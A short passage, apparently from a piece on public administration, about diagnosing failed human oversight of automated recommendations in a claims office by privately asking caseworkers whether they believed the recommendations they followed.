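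To decide how to fix a failed oversight arrangement, the office also needs to ask caseworkers privately, on a few randomly chosen claims, whether they believe the recommendation. If most caseworkers who followed a wrong recommendation believed it, they need better evidence or more time with the file. If many followed it despite thinking it was wrong, more training in spotting errors would help little, and the office should look at what happens to caseworkers whose overrides turn out badly.
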